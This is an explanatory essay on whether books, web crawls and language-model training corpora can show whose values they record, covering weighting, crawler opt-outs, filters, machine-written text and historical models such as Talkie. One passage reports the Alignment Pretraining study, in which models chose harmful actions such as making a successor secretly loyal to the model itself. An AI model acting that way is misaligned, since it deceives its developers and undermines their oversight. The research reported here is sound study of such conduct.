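Even a perfect measure of the values in a text would not show whose values they are. Books may reflect more than their authors' values, since publishers choose manuscripts they expect to sell and novelists try to reproduce how people talk. But authors, buyers, readers and the general population are different groups, and a researcher who wants to study one of them has to weight the texts accordingly.

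Whether a corpus is weighted by titles, copies sold or readers can determine whether a word's frequency appears to rise or fall. In an invented example, half of all titles are devotional books and half are novels. Devotional books make up 20% of copies sold. Each copy of a devotional book has one reader, and each copy of a novel has four. Over time, "duty" falls from 400 to 300 occurrences per million words in devotional books and rises from 100 to 120 in novels.

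| Whose values | How each book counts | Devotional share | "Duty" per million at the start | "Duty" per million later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' | Once per title | 50% | 250 | 210 |
| Buyers' | By copies sold | 20% | 160 | 156 |
| Readers' | By number of readers | 6% | 118 | 131 |

The word "duty" is clearly declining in the books people write, has barely changed in the books people buy, and is becoming more common in the books people read. All three figures are correct, and Google's corpus gives roughly the first.

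Reweighting books cannot make them represent everyone's values. If men wrote 80% of a period's text, a researcher could count each page by a woman four times to give the sexes equal weight. This assumes that women who published had the same values as women who didn't, which is doubtful for a time when few women had the schooling or leisure to write. Enslaved Americans in 1800 left almost no published text, so reweighting cannot recover their values.

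The spread of literacy makes comparisons over time harder. Grant expected books to become more representative as more people could write and publish. If he is right, the early part of a curve reflects a narrow class and the late part a much wider public. Some of the change along the curve would then come from differences between social groups, even if no group had changed its values.

Even with wider access to publishing, experts are not typical of the public. Yun and colleagues cite a survey on responsible AI by Jakesch and others, in which practitioners put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public prioritised safety, privacy and performance. A corpus of professional writing about responsible AI would presumably reflect the practitioners' priorities more than the public's.

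Using the texts as collected is also a choice about how to weight them. Counting each title once favours people with the education and time to write books. Counting by sales favours people with money to buy them, and counting each person equally reflects a belief that everyone's values matter equally. A historian of ideas may have good reason to study authors, and an advertiser to study buyers. But if someone wants to know which values should guide a decision that affects everybody, choosing the weights is partly a moral question that better data cannot settle.

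### The case for considered argument

One argument for giving published text extra weight is that it records what people think after reflection. A survey respondent may spend ten seconds on a question about honesty, while someone who writes a book on the subject has spent months on it, has probably faced an editor's objections, and has to defend the result in public under their own name. Yun and colleagues quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks that AI systems should follow fair principles that can win people's "reflective endorsement" despite their moral disagreements. If reflection matters this much, a record of reasons seems more useful than a tally of first reactions. The study by Boyd and colleagues offers modest support. It asked people to "stand back and explore" their values in essays, and these essays were related to more of their behaviour than the questionnaire was.

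A corpus that gives published arguments their own weight can preserve a moral insight before most people share it. Opponents of slavery, for example, were once a small minority who published many pamphlets and books. Weighting texts by population would have made their view nearly invisible in the decades when they were developing the arguments that later prevailed.

But slavery's defenders also published considered arguments, and enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had the least chance to publish theirs. Careful reflection by one class on the lives of another can still leave out what matters most. The strength of an argument also doesn't depend on how often it is printed, yet a word count gives a thousand copies of a pamphlet a thousand times the weight of one. The case for published text therefore supports reading the arguments and judging them, but gives little support to counting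 their words.

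## Training corpora as samples of human values

A word count loses the reasons behind a published argument. A language model keeps more of them because its training uses every word in context. When a swindler in a story praises honesty, for example, the earlier pages that exposed his fraud help the model predict how other characters will answer him. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should learn what people want from how people behave. He counts the written record as evidence because so much of it describes people doing things and other people reacting.

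A model can learn from the sentence "he left without even thanking her" that people expect thanks. The web also holds writing by millions of people who would never have published a book. Together, these points make the best case for treating a training corpus as a record of human values, and they answer some of the objections to word counts.

Training adjusts a model slightly for every token, so a view that fills ten million pages will usually influence it more than one that fills a thousand. The composition of the corpus therefore matters. A claim about people today requires a sample of those people, and comparing a model trained on the web of 2019 with one trained on the web of 2026 also requires sampling both corpora the same way.

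### What a crawl collects

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined the websites behind three popular corpora made from this archive in *Consent in Crisis*. The sites that supply the most text are mainly news sites, encyclopedias and social media, while the far more numerous small sites mainly belong to organisations, bloggers and shops.

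*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined who creates websites, using 10.3 million sites, mostly in English, that had a page describing their creator. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Among individuals, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, and most of the sites with a stated location were American or British. Website creators are a much wider group than book writers, but the group still leans towards people and firms with something to promote.

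Google Books includes each edition once, but a web crawl collects individual pages, so a shop with 100,000 product descriptions can outweigh a thousand diaries. Librarians chose most of the books in Google Books, whereas a crawler collects whatever it can reach and is allowed to fetch.

### Sites that refuse

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay off some or all of its pages, but compliance is voluntary. Longpre and colleagues tracked these files on 14,000 sites. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in the three corpora that came from sites fully barring at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% to between 5 and 7%. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33%, and for news text on those sites from 3% to nearly 45%. They expected crawls that respect these requests to shift from news and forums towards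 the sites of organisations and shops.

Sites also block some developers' crawlers more than others. Among the largest sites in C4, one of the corpora, those that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the text, while those that barred Meta's held 4.1%. Two companies that crawled the web on the same day and obeyed every robots.txt file would therefore have collected different mixtures of text.

News sites have continued to withdraw since then. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75% of the publishers in its sample had barred an OpenAI crawler at some point. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that a rating organisation had judged unreliable. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with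 9.1% of the unreliable ones. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

Slightly more than half of reputable news sites bar OpenAI's main crawler, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites do. Suppose a crawl holds nine pages of reputable news for every page of misinformation. If blocking removes half of the reputable pages and 5% of the misinformation, misinformation's share of the news pages rises from 10% to about 17%. The rise comes entirely from the blocking, since no one has written anything new or changed their mind.

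Outside the news industry, few websites opt out of AI training, and when one does, the owner often did not make the choice. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3,445,751 working sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In 78% of the Czech cases, a shop platform or hosting company had written the refusal into its customers' files by default. One such company can remove thousands of shops from future corpora without the shopkeepers having considered it.

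Cloudflare, which carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic, could have a much larger effect. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Lawenda describes a narrower change, in which Cloudflare now asks the owners of new sites whether to block them. Either way, a single intermediary can alter the supply of text, much as the switch from libraries to publishers altered Google Books.

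A closer parallel to websites refusing crawlers is the disappearance of Harvard's books from the Google corpus after 1922. Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt file only when it visits, so its archive keeps the pages it copied before the site refused. A newspaper that barred the crawler in 2024 may still supply its articles from 2015 but none from 2026. Its record therefore ends at a date unrelated to its readers' values. Unlike the copyright dates, which affected Harvard's books whatever their content, today's refusals come disproportionately from professional journalism.

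Studies of websites that refuse crawlers also often undercount them, because researchers draw their lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out those that have always blocked its crawler. Lawenda checked such lists against a random sample of 10,000 names from the Slovak domain registry and found that they missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

### How much the refusals change

Excluding sites that bar AI crawlers may have only a modest overall effect on a corpus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every site that barred AI crawlers in January 2025 from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and lost 8% of the text. The shares of news and of science and technology fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the mixture otherwise changed little.

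Fan and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on the corpus with and without these sites. The average scores on ten tests of general knowledge were almost the same, at 42.5 and 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers left the average at 42.6. One reason the scores changed so little is that other sites republish the news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with the *New York Times*, and removing the sites that had refused lowered this only to 0.267%.

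These results concern knowledge. A model can learn who won an election from a republished report, so losing the original may not matter. But a newspaper's judgement about which events deserve outrage is spread across thousands of articles, and a few surviving copies may not convey it. Fan and colleagues did not test whether losing the originals affects how well a model learns such judgements.

Governments have reason to make their own text easy to collect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for documents that overlapped heavily with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found over 3.1 million such documents, 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions,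 the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the term. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extends the search for state media in training corpora to 114 languages.

Google Books has a similar problem in its German corpus from the Nazi years, when censorship shaped what authors could print. A historian who knows when and where a book was published can allow for that censorship. This is harder on the web, because only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other pages, where nothing marked them as official.

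### Choosing languages and removing copies

Developers discard much of the text that a crawler collects. To build an English corpus, they first run a program that estimates how likely each page is to be in English and drops those that score too low. Lucy and colleagues found that such programs can remove English writing from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they treat each page as being in a single language. A page from Cairo that mixes English with Arabic is therefore more likely to be removed than a page from Leeds written only in English.

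Google Books also covers only some languages, but it counts each one separately, so German books cannot change the English curve. A multilingual model, however, learns from all its languages together. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave answers more favourable to China when they asked it the same political questions in Chinese rather than English. It is therefore unclear which people such a model would represent, even at one moment.

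If a thousand sites carry the same press release, a developer who removes every duplicate counts it once. This keeps repetition from being mistaken for agreement. But it also removes real evidence of what people value, since people who copy out a prayer or a poem may do so because they care about it.

Copies on the web are rarely exact. Newspapers trim agency reports, and bloggers paste paragraphs into their own posts. The Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched share long passages with official news but are not identical to it, so a program that looks only for whole duplicates would miss many of them. An institution that can get its wording repeated in slightly different forms therefore gains a larger share of the corpus than one whose text appears in a single place.

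### Quality filters

Developers next try to keep the better pages, often with a program that scores pages by how closely they resemble text the developers already trust. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 (2020). They trained it to distinguish three trusted collections (Wikipedia, a large set of books, and web pages popular on Reddit) from random pages in Common Crawl. This choice of trusted text favours some writers. About 71% of Reddit's users in 2016 were men, and 59% were between 18 and 29.

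Gururangan and colleagues then applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. After allowing for length and pronouns, an opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The scores did not correspond to other measures of quality, such as literary prizes or the factual reliability of news sites.

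The school papers all used the same website template, so they were not a random sample, and their articles never went into a training corpus. But the study shows how a filter can change the apparent values of a population. If developers adopt a similar filter, first-person writing becomes rarer in their corpora even if people write as personally as ever. In Google Books, first-person writing became more common after 2000, when novels took up a larger share.

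Simpler filters have similar effects. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters for quality and language, including a set of rules about length, repetition, symbols and common words that DeepMind had used for its model Gopher. The rules removed 47% of the pages from one group of fashion sites but 19% of those from law sites. They also removed 42% of the pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors. Many of the rejected pages contained little more than product names next to pictures, so the rules worked roughly as their designers intended. Even so, they reduce the share of pages from people who express themselves mainly through images or objects and increase the share from people who write paragraphs.

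Other filters search for offensive words or hostile language. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on sentences from Common Crawl. A list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention people who are not transgender. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, respectively. All of these sentences had set off at least one of the four filters, so the figures compare what each filter catches but do not measure the share of all such mentions that a corpus loses.

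Two students also judged 500 sentences for the same study and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the filters look worse than they would on typical text. Still, a word list can't distinguish a writer who reclaims an insult from one who uses it to wound, just as a word count can't distinguish praise of integrity from denial of it.

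University libraries acted as a quality filter for Google Books, but their purchasing habits changed slowly, and their past decisions not to buy popular romances cannot be reversed. A developer can rewrite a web filter in an afternoon and apply it to the entire archived web. Two models trained on the same crawl may therefore differ only because the crawl was filtered differently, and a researcher who interprets the difference as a change in society would be reporting a composition artifact.

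### Weighting the sources

Finally, developers decide how often a model will see each source. Pretraining for OLMo 3, an open model, used broad web text for the first 90% of the computation and a smaller, more carefully filtered collection for the last 10%. Historians reweight their sources too, but a historian might do so to match the genre shares of a period's publishing, while a developer usually wants a capable model.

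Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, show how strongly test scores can reward a particular choice of text. They compared the vocabulary of a corpus with that of a test. If Q(w) is a word's relative frequency in the test and P(w) its relative frequency in the corpus, the mismatch in bits is

−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

added up over all the words in the test. If a word makes up 1% of the test and its frequency in the corpus halves, the mismatch grows by 0.01 bits, provided nothing else changes.

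Kim and colleagues ranked the documents in a web corpus by how much each added to the mismatch between the corpus and seven tests of science and common sense. They discarded the worst documents and trained new models on equal amounts of what remained. In one corpus, accuracy rose at every step as they cut the share kept from 100% to 20%, by about 14 percentage points for each bit of mismatch removed. Scores on four other tests showed no such trend.

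A developer who selects text in this way pulls the corpus towards the language of exam questions. Prayers, gossip and family quarrels contain plenty of evidence about values but may share little vocabulary with a science test, so they would tend to make up less of the corpus. Google's engineers tried to exclude bad scans and unreliable dates, but they did not choose books to improve a score.

### Machine-written text

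Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the web has also filled with machine-generated text. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a widely used collection of word frequencies in many languages, and announced in September 2024 that it would receive no more updates. Its data end around 2021. Speer explained that generated text had polluted the open web, one of the collection's sources, and pointed to the word "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people did. Twitter and Reddit, two sources of conversational language, had also stopped offering their data freely.

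Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written depend on what counts as machine-written. The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran a detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl and concluded that machines had written about half of those published since late 2024. The search-tools company Ahrefs examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some machine-written text on about three quarters of them, though only a few per cent were entirely machine-written. Both firms relied on detectors, which make mistakes. Graphite's sample also leaves out sites that block Common Crawl, many of them newspapers with paid reporters, so its figure may be too high for the web as a whole.

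The closest parallel in Google Books to machine-written pages is the surge in BiblioBazaar reprints in 2008. In both cases, a new technology made it almost free to add titles or pages, and the sudden increase changed word frequencies for reasons unrelated to what people cared about. The reprints were easy to recognise because they contained the company's name, but machine-written pages are seldom labelled, and a person may have edited them.

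The reprints also preserved what real people had once thought, whereas a page written by a chatbot expresses the values that its developer encouraged in post-training, adjusted by the user's request. If the page enters the next corpus, the next model may learn those values as though a person had held them. For example, if chatbots recommend compromise in family disputes more often than people do, and their advice becomes common on the web, a later researcher could conclude that the public is more conciliatory than it is.

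Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. They know which documents they generated, so the composition is easier to control. This has made possible some of the best experiments on training data.

### Do models take on the politics of their text?

A biased sample matters less if models do not absorb the values in their text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three open models whose training data do not overlap. They used language models to classify random samples of the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and then to judge whether the political ones supported or opposed eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration. Over 90% of the documents in every dataset were neutral.

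They also asked the trained models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Each statement appeared in 72 versions, and they collected 30 answers to each version. They then compared the models' positions on the eight policies with the balance of support and opposition in the training text.

| Training text | Model and stage | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
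|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, first stage of post-training | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, second stage of post-training | 4.46 | 0.93 |

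Correlations this high would be expected if models acquire their political positions from text, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only eight policies, and the positions in the four pretraining corpora are similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match the Pile nearly as well as RefinedWeb, although Falcon was not trained on the Pile. Testing whether a different mixture would have produced a different model requires training a model on a different mixture.

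The same limit applies to the preference for "Freedom" in models based on Llama and for "Love" in those based on Gemma. Christian and colleagues compared all 21 pairings of the two families' chat models below a certain size and found the difference in every pairing, and it generally grew with model size. But the two families come from different companies and differ in many ways besides their training text.

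### Experiments that change the text

Two papers from 2023 began to isolate the effect of the training text. Feng and colleagues, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, further trained existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' answers to a political questionnaire mostly moved towards the politics of the added text, although the shifts were usually small. Chu and colleagues, in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, trained models on content from particular news outlets. The models' predictions helped forecast how those outlets' audiences would answer surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. This is good evidence that news text contains traces of its audience's opinions, but it does not show whether the news formed those opinions or people chose news they agreed with.

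Waight and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version. They trained Meta's Llama 2 further on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then gave each model the same kind of English post-training. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had a similar but smaller effect.

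Because the topics and dates were matched, both sets of news mention the same leaders and meetings, and a count of political terms might hardly distinguish them. The model's answers still differed, so it had learned something about how the articles treated their subjects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles answered no and referred to a people's democracy. However, Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese text, and the same number of articles would presumably have less effect in a corpus that already contained a lot of it.

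In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They described situations to each model and offered it two actions, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to the model itself. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with most discussion of AI removed from the corpus, 9% with machine-written documents about well-behaved AI systems added as about 1% of the text, and 51% with documents about badly behaved ones added.

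The team had written thousands of documents, on average, for each of these questions, so the models might have learned the answers to particular situations. They therefore held out 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents. On those, the documents showing good conduct still reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while those showing bad conduct made no difference. A small amount of text can thus have a large effect when it bears directly on the question, so a genre's share of the corpus is a poor guide to its influence on a particular value.

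Research on knowledge and skills supports the same conclusion. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact generally made a model more likely to learn it and removing them generally made it less likely, though removal did not always prevent learning. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matching small models on either a 1911 encyclopedia or a mixture of everyday speech and simple text. The everyday mixture gave better grammar scores in all 20 comparisons, while the encyclopedia gave better object-tracking results in 18 of 20. The experiments by Kim and colleagues also measured accuracy, which does not show whether or how a corpus that improves a model's science score would change its judgment of a lie.

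The experiments on values support part of the fifth premise, since changing the text does change the values a model expresses. But a government scripted some of the text that changed the models' values, and other models wrote the rest, so it was not a record of what people in general valued. Training passes on what a text conveys whether or not anyone believed it. The experiments also added or removed text on only one subject at a time, so they do not show what would happen to the views a model expresses on duty or kindness if, for example, sermons doubled their share of the corpus and shop pages halved theirs.

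### What survives post-training

Most people only use models that have gone through post-training, which could erase these effects. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that the first stage of post-training, training on example answers, generally sets a model's values and that the later stage, training on preferences, rarely changes them much. If so, a few million conversations chosen by a developer could affect a model's values more than trillions of words from the web.

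Other experiments found that some of the influence of pretraining remains after further training. Waight and colleagues detected the effect of scripted news after post-training. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on different base models with identical preference data, and the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions also persisted.

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text then chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included the well-behaved examples. The gap narrowed from 36 percentage points before post-training to 25, although the instructions also differed. The model whose training included the badly behaved documents now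 made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of the documents' effect before post-training. A corpus can therefore influence the finished model in a direction that its content alone would not predict.

These results are consistent with each other if post-training mainly changes values on the subjects it covers. Bhatia and colleagues measured views on contested topics such as immigration, on which developers' example answers are often neutral. The safety examples that Tice and colleagues used dealt largely with toxic language and dangerous requests, and hardly at all with AI systems that deceive their makers or seek power, so little in them would overwrite what the models had learned about such systems in pretraining. If so, the values of the web are most likely to survive on questions that a developer did not anticipate.

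## Historical language models as stand-ins for past people

If models take on some of the values in their training text, a model trained only on old text might answer questions that nobody asked people at the time. Four psychologists proposed this use in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024). A historical language model is one trained, or trained further, on text from a past period. Researchers also call it a vintage model if none of its training text is later.

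Psychologists who study the past have to infer values from indirect evidence such as divorce records, crime figures and the words in books, Michael Varnum explained in a Scientific American podcast interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* The appeal of a historical model, he said, is that it could take the same surveys and experiments as living volunteers. The proposal is that the answers of these simulated respondents, termed "faux individuals", can in principle reflect the psychology of past societies, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*.

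Varnum gave two reasons for optimism. In one study, ChatGPT simulated participants in 70 large survey experiments, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. Current models also resemble Western, English-speaking populations more than others, presumably because those populations wrote most of the training text, so a different corpus should produce a different mentality. But if a model's answers depend on who wrote most of its text, they will also change whenever the mix of writers does. And researchers could check the correlation only because they could survey living people.

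Varnum conceded that surviving writing comes mostly from educated elites. He suggested reweighting a model's answers using what psychologists know about social class, and comparing the results with other historical records. The first remedy assumes that class affected people's thinking in ancient Rome much as it does now, which is the kind of question this research is meant to answer. The second is more promising, and some researchers have begun to try it. His co-author Nicolas Baumard was blunter about historical psychology in general. "What we are studying is a fraction of humanity," he told Science News for the article *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?*

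### Telling a modern model what year it is

The simplest way to simulate the past is to ask an ordinary chatbot to answer as people would have in a given year. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that the answers of a model trained in the present may reflect today's knowledge and norms, however carefully the user words the request. For recent decades, researchers can use surveys to measure this problem.

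Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in two different years. They asked six modern models, including GPT-5.4, to predict what percentage of people chose each answer in each year.

Saha and colleagues measured how far opinion moved with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For each answer except the last, they calculated the share of people who chose that answer or an earlier one, then averaged the absolute changes in these shares. In Bangladesh, for example, the share who called army rule "very good" rose from 1.0% in 1996 to 13.1% in 2018. The share who called it at least "fairly good" rose from 6.8% to 39.0%, and the share who chose anything better than "very bad" rose from 29.9% to 61.2%.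 These changes average about 25 percentage points, a distance of 0.25. Saha and colleagues class a distance of 0.20 or more as a very strong shift.

The analysis excluded the quarter of questions that each model seemed to know least about. In 80 to 87% of the remaining pairs in which opinion had moved by more than 0.03, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the answers from just one of those years. Each prediction was closer to its own year's answers in only 9 to 15% of these pairs. On average, naming the year in the prompt helped little or not at all, although naming the earlier year did help when opinion had changed greatly.

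The models predicted the direction of opinion change better than its size. For large shifts in views on family and life priorities, they got the direction right in 82 to 94% of cases, compared with about half for democracy and social inequality. This fits the earlier finding that models represent national values accurately across countries but unreliably over time. If models largely miss changes that pollsters recorded within the past 40 years, there is little reason to trust their estimates of people's values in 1850.

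### A model for each century

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, made 18 models as stand-ins for past people. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, a modern model, and trained them further, separately for each century, on text from the 13th to the 21st. They worry that AI systems trained on today's opinions will entrench today's moral mistakes. They want such systems to learn how moral views improved in the past, as they did on slavery, and to anticipate further improvement.

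The text came from four sources. Multiplying the number of documents by their average length gives each source's share.

| Source | Documents | Average characters per document | Share of all characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law | 1,752,484 | 15,146 | 69% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 115,688 | 18% |
| Internet Archive | 13,319 | 314,328 | 11% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 309,769 | 3% |

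Early English Books Online collects English printing from 1473 to about 1700. The Pile of Law consists mostly of American legal and government documents, with some letters by the country's founders, so it contributes almost nothing from before the 18th century. The models for the 16th and 20th centuries were therefore trained on different kinds of documents as well as different periods.

Qiu and colleagues also measured values in the texts directly. They had GPT-4 score a sample of passages from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, including religion, then trained a statistical model to score the rest. Scores for religion peaked in the 16th century and fell sharply after the 17th. They attributed the peak to the Reformation and the fall to the Enlightenment, scientific discovery and political revolution.

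But the rise and fall also match the period that Early English Books Online covers. Suppose early printed books have an average religion score of 0.6 and legal documents 0.05. A century represented only by early printed books would score 0.6, and one represented by nine-tenths legal documents and one-tenth early printed books would score about 0.1, even if neither kind of writing had become less religious. Some of the peak may well be real, since the Reformation led people to print a great many religious books, but we cannot tell how much from these sources.

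The low modern end of the curve is also poorly measured. For the 19th and 21st centuries, the statistical model predicted GPT-4's religion scores less accurately than guessing the century's average would have. This can happen when a century's texts differ little in how religious they are, so the averages may still be roughly right, but the scores are a weak basis for comparing centuries.

Qiu and colleagues warn that changes in the sources over time may bias results, and they suggest selecting sources more carefully or reweighting them. But reweighting cannot help here, because there are no American court opinions from the 16th century.

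Modern text also influenced the models in two ways. Llama 3 had already been trained on a vast amount of recent text, and the additional training did not remove the effects of that earlier training. Qiu and colleagues also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean up the old documents, and instructed it to translate "ancient English or non-English languages into modern English". The translation could easily replace a word for an old moral idea with the nearest current one. Project Gutenberg's text for 1269, for instance, is an English version of a religious allegory about Saint Francis and poverty, with a modern transcriber's note.

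One sample answer shows the modern influence. The 13th-century model's answer to a question about the relation between God and the king was that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern textbook might describe other people's beliefs this way, but someone who believed that God appointed kings probably wouldn't.

Qiu and colleagues asked the models questions on 19 moral dimensions and found that on some groups of dimensions, the answers were similar across all nine centuries. They suggested that basic morality has been stable. The models may instead have answered alike because they all started from Llama 3. Qiu and colleagues acknowledged that the models had "limited ability" to reflect historical trends in values.

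Some of the methods that Qiu and colleagues tested extend the trend in the models' answers into the next century. Such a method could learn to continue a shift in the corpus from religious books to legal documents as though it were moral progress, which is a problem for the project's main purpose.

### Talkie and its etiquette manuals

Training a model from scratch avoids building on one already trained on modern text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a vintage model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which they described in *Introducing talkie*. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The historian Benjamin Breen, in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, compared using such a model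 to talking to "the collective consciousness of an era".

It is hard to say which period Talkie represents. Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then, so the date has no particular cultural significance. The corpus also contains much older text, and ordinary training does nothing to favor the opinions of 1930 over those of 1860. The announcement lists the kinds of text in the corpus but not their shares, so readers cannot tell whether newspapers or patents dominate.

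Some later text also got into the training data, through misdated documents or old books with modern introductions. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Levine and colleagues had built a filter to catch anachronisms and are working on better filters.

Levine and colleagues needed example questions and answers to make the base model converse. Ordinary chatbot data would have brought in modern knowledge and manners, so they made examples from old books with a regular structure, including cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, letter-writing manuals and etiquette guides such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859).

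It is therefore unclear whose morals Talkie's answers express. An etiquette manual describes how its author thinks people should behave, and readers buy it because they are unsure or want to rise socially. Its advice may poorly reflect how most people behaved, or even how they thought they should. Since Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers generally set a model's expressed values, a small number of manuals could influence Talkie's advice more than millions of newspaper pages. Nobody has tested this, but a researcher could by having the base model and the conversational version complete the same moral sentences.

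Modern chatbots also shaped Talkie's answers. Levine and colleagues generated practice requests, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge Talkie's replies, and trained Talkie towards the ones it preferred. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Because the judge rated how well Talkie followed instructions, its feedback may have had little effect on Talkie's moral views. Still, Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after such training.

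### A model built from Harvard's library

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, criticised Talkie for its leaks and its modern feedback. They trained their own model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, most of it from the 19th century.

Each example answer for TypewriterLM could contain only words from the historical passage it came from, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. TypewriterLM's own base model was then trained to write questions for a larger set of 287,860 question-answer pairs, though a modern model still filtered the pairs for quality.

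Luo and colleagues report that books from Harvard Library supply 97.7% of the tokens in TypewriterLM's corpus and books from the British Library 1.7%. Parliamentary debates make up 0.36%. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, are probably the corpus's best source for the speech of servants and labourers, but they make up only 0.07%. TypewriterLM is therefore largely a model of what Harvard acquired and kept, so the objections to the library-based part of Google Books also apply to it.

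Luo and colleagues checked the cutoff by measuring the probability TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. As expected, the model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913. This is good evidence that the model learned little about later events, but it does not show whose values the model's output reflects.

If TypewriterLM and Talkie answer the same moral questions differently, the difference may not reflect a change in values between 1913 and 1930. Talkie's corpus includes newspapers, periodicals and patents, while TypewriterLM's is almost all library books. The models also differ in size and in how their developers taught them to converse, and either could explain the different answers.

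### What Talkie's modern twin can isolate

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. If the two base models answer a question differently, the difference must come from the text, not from the models' size or design.

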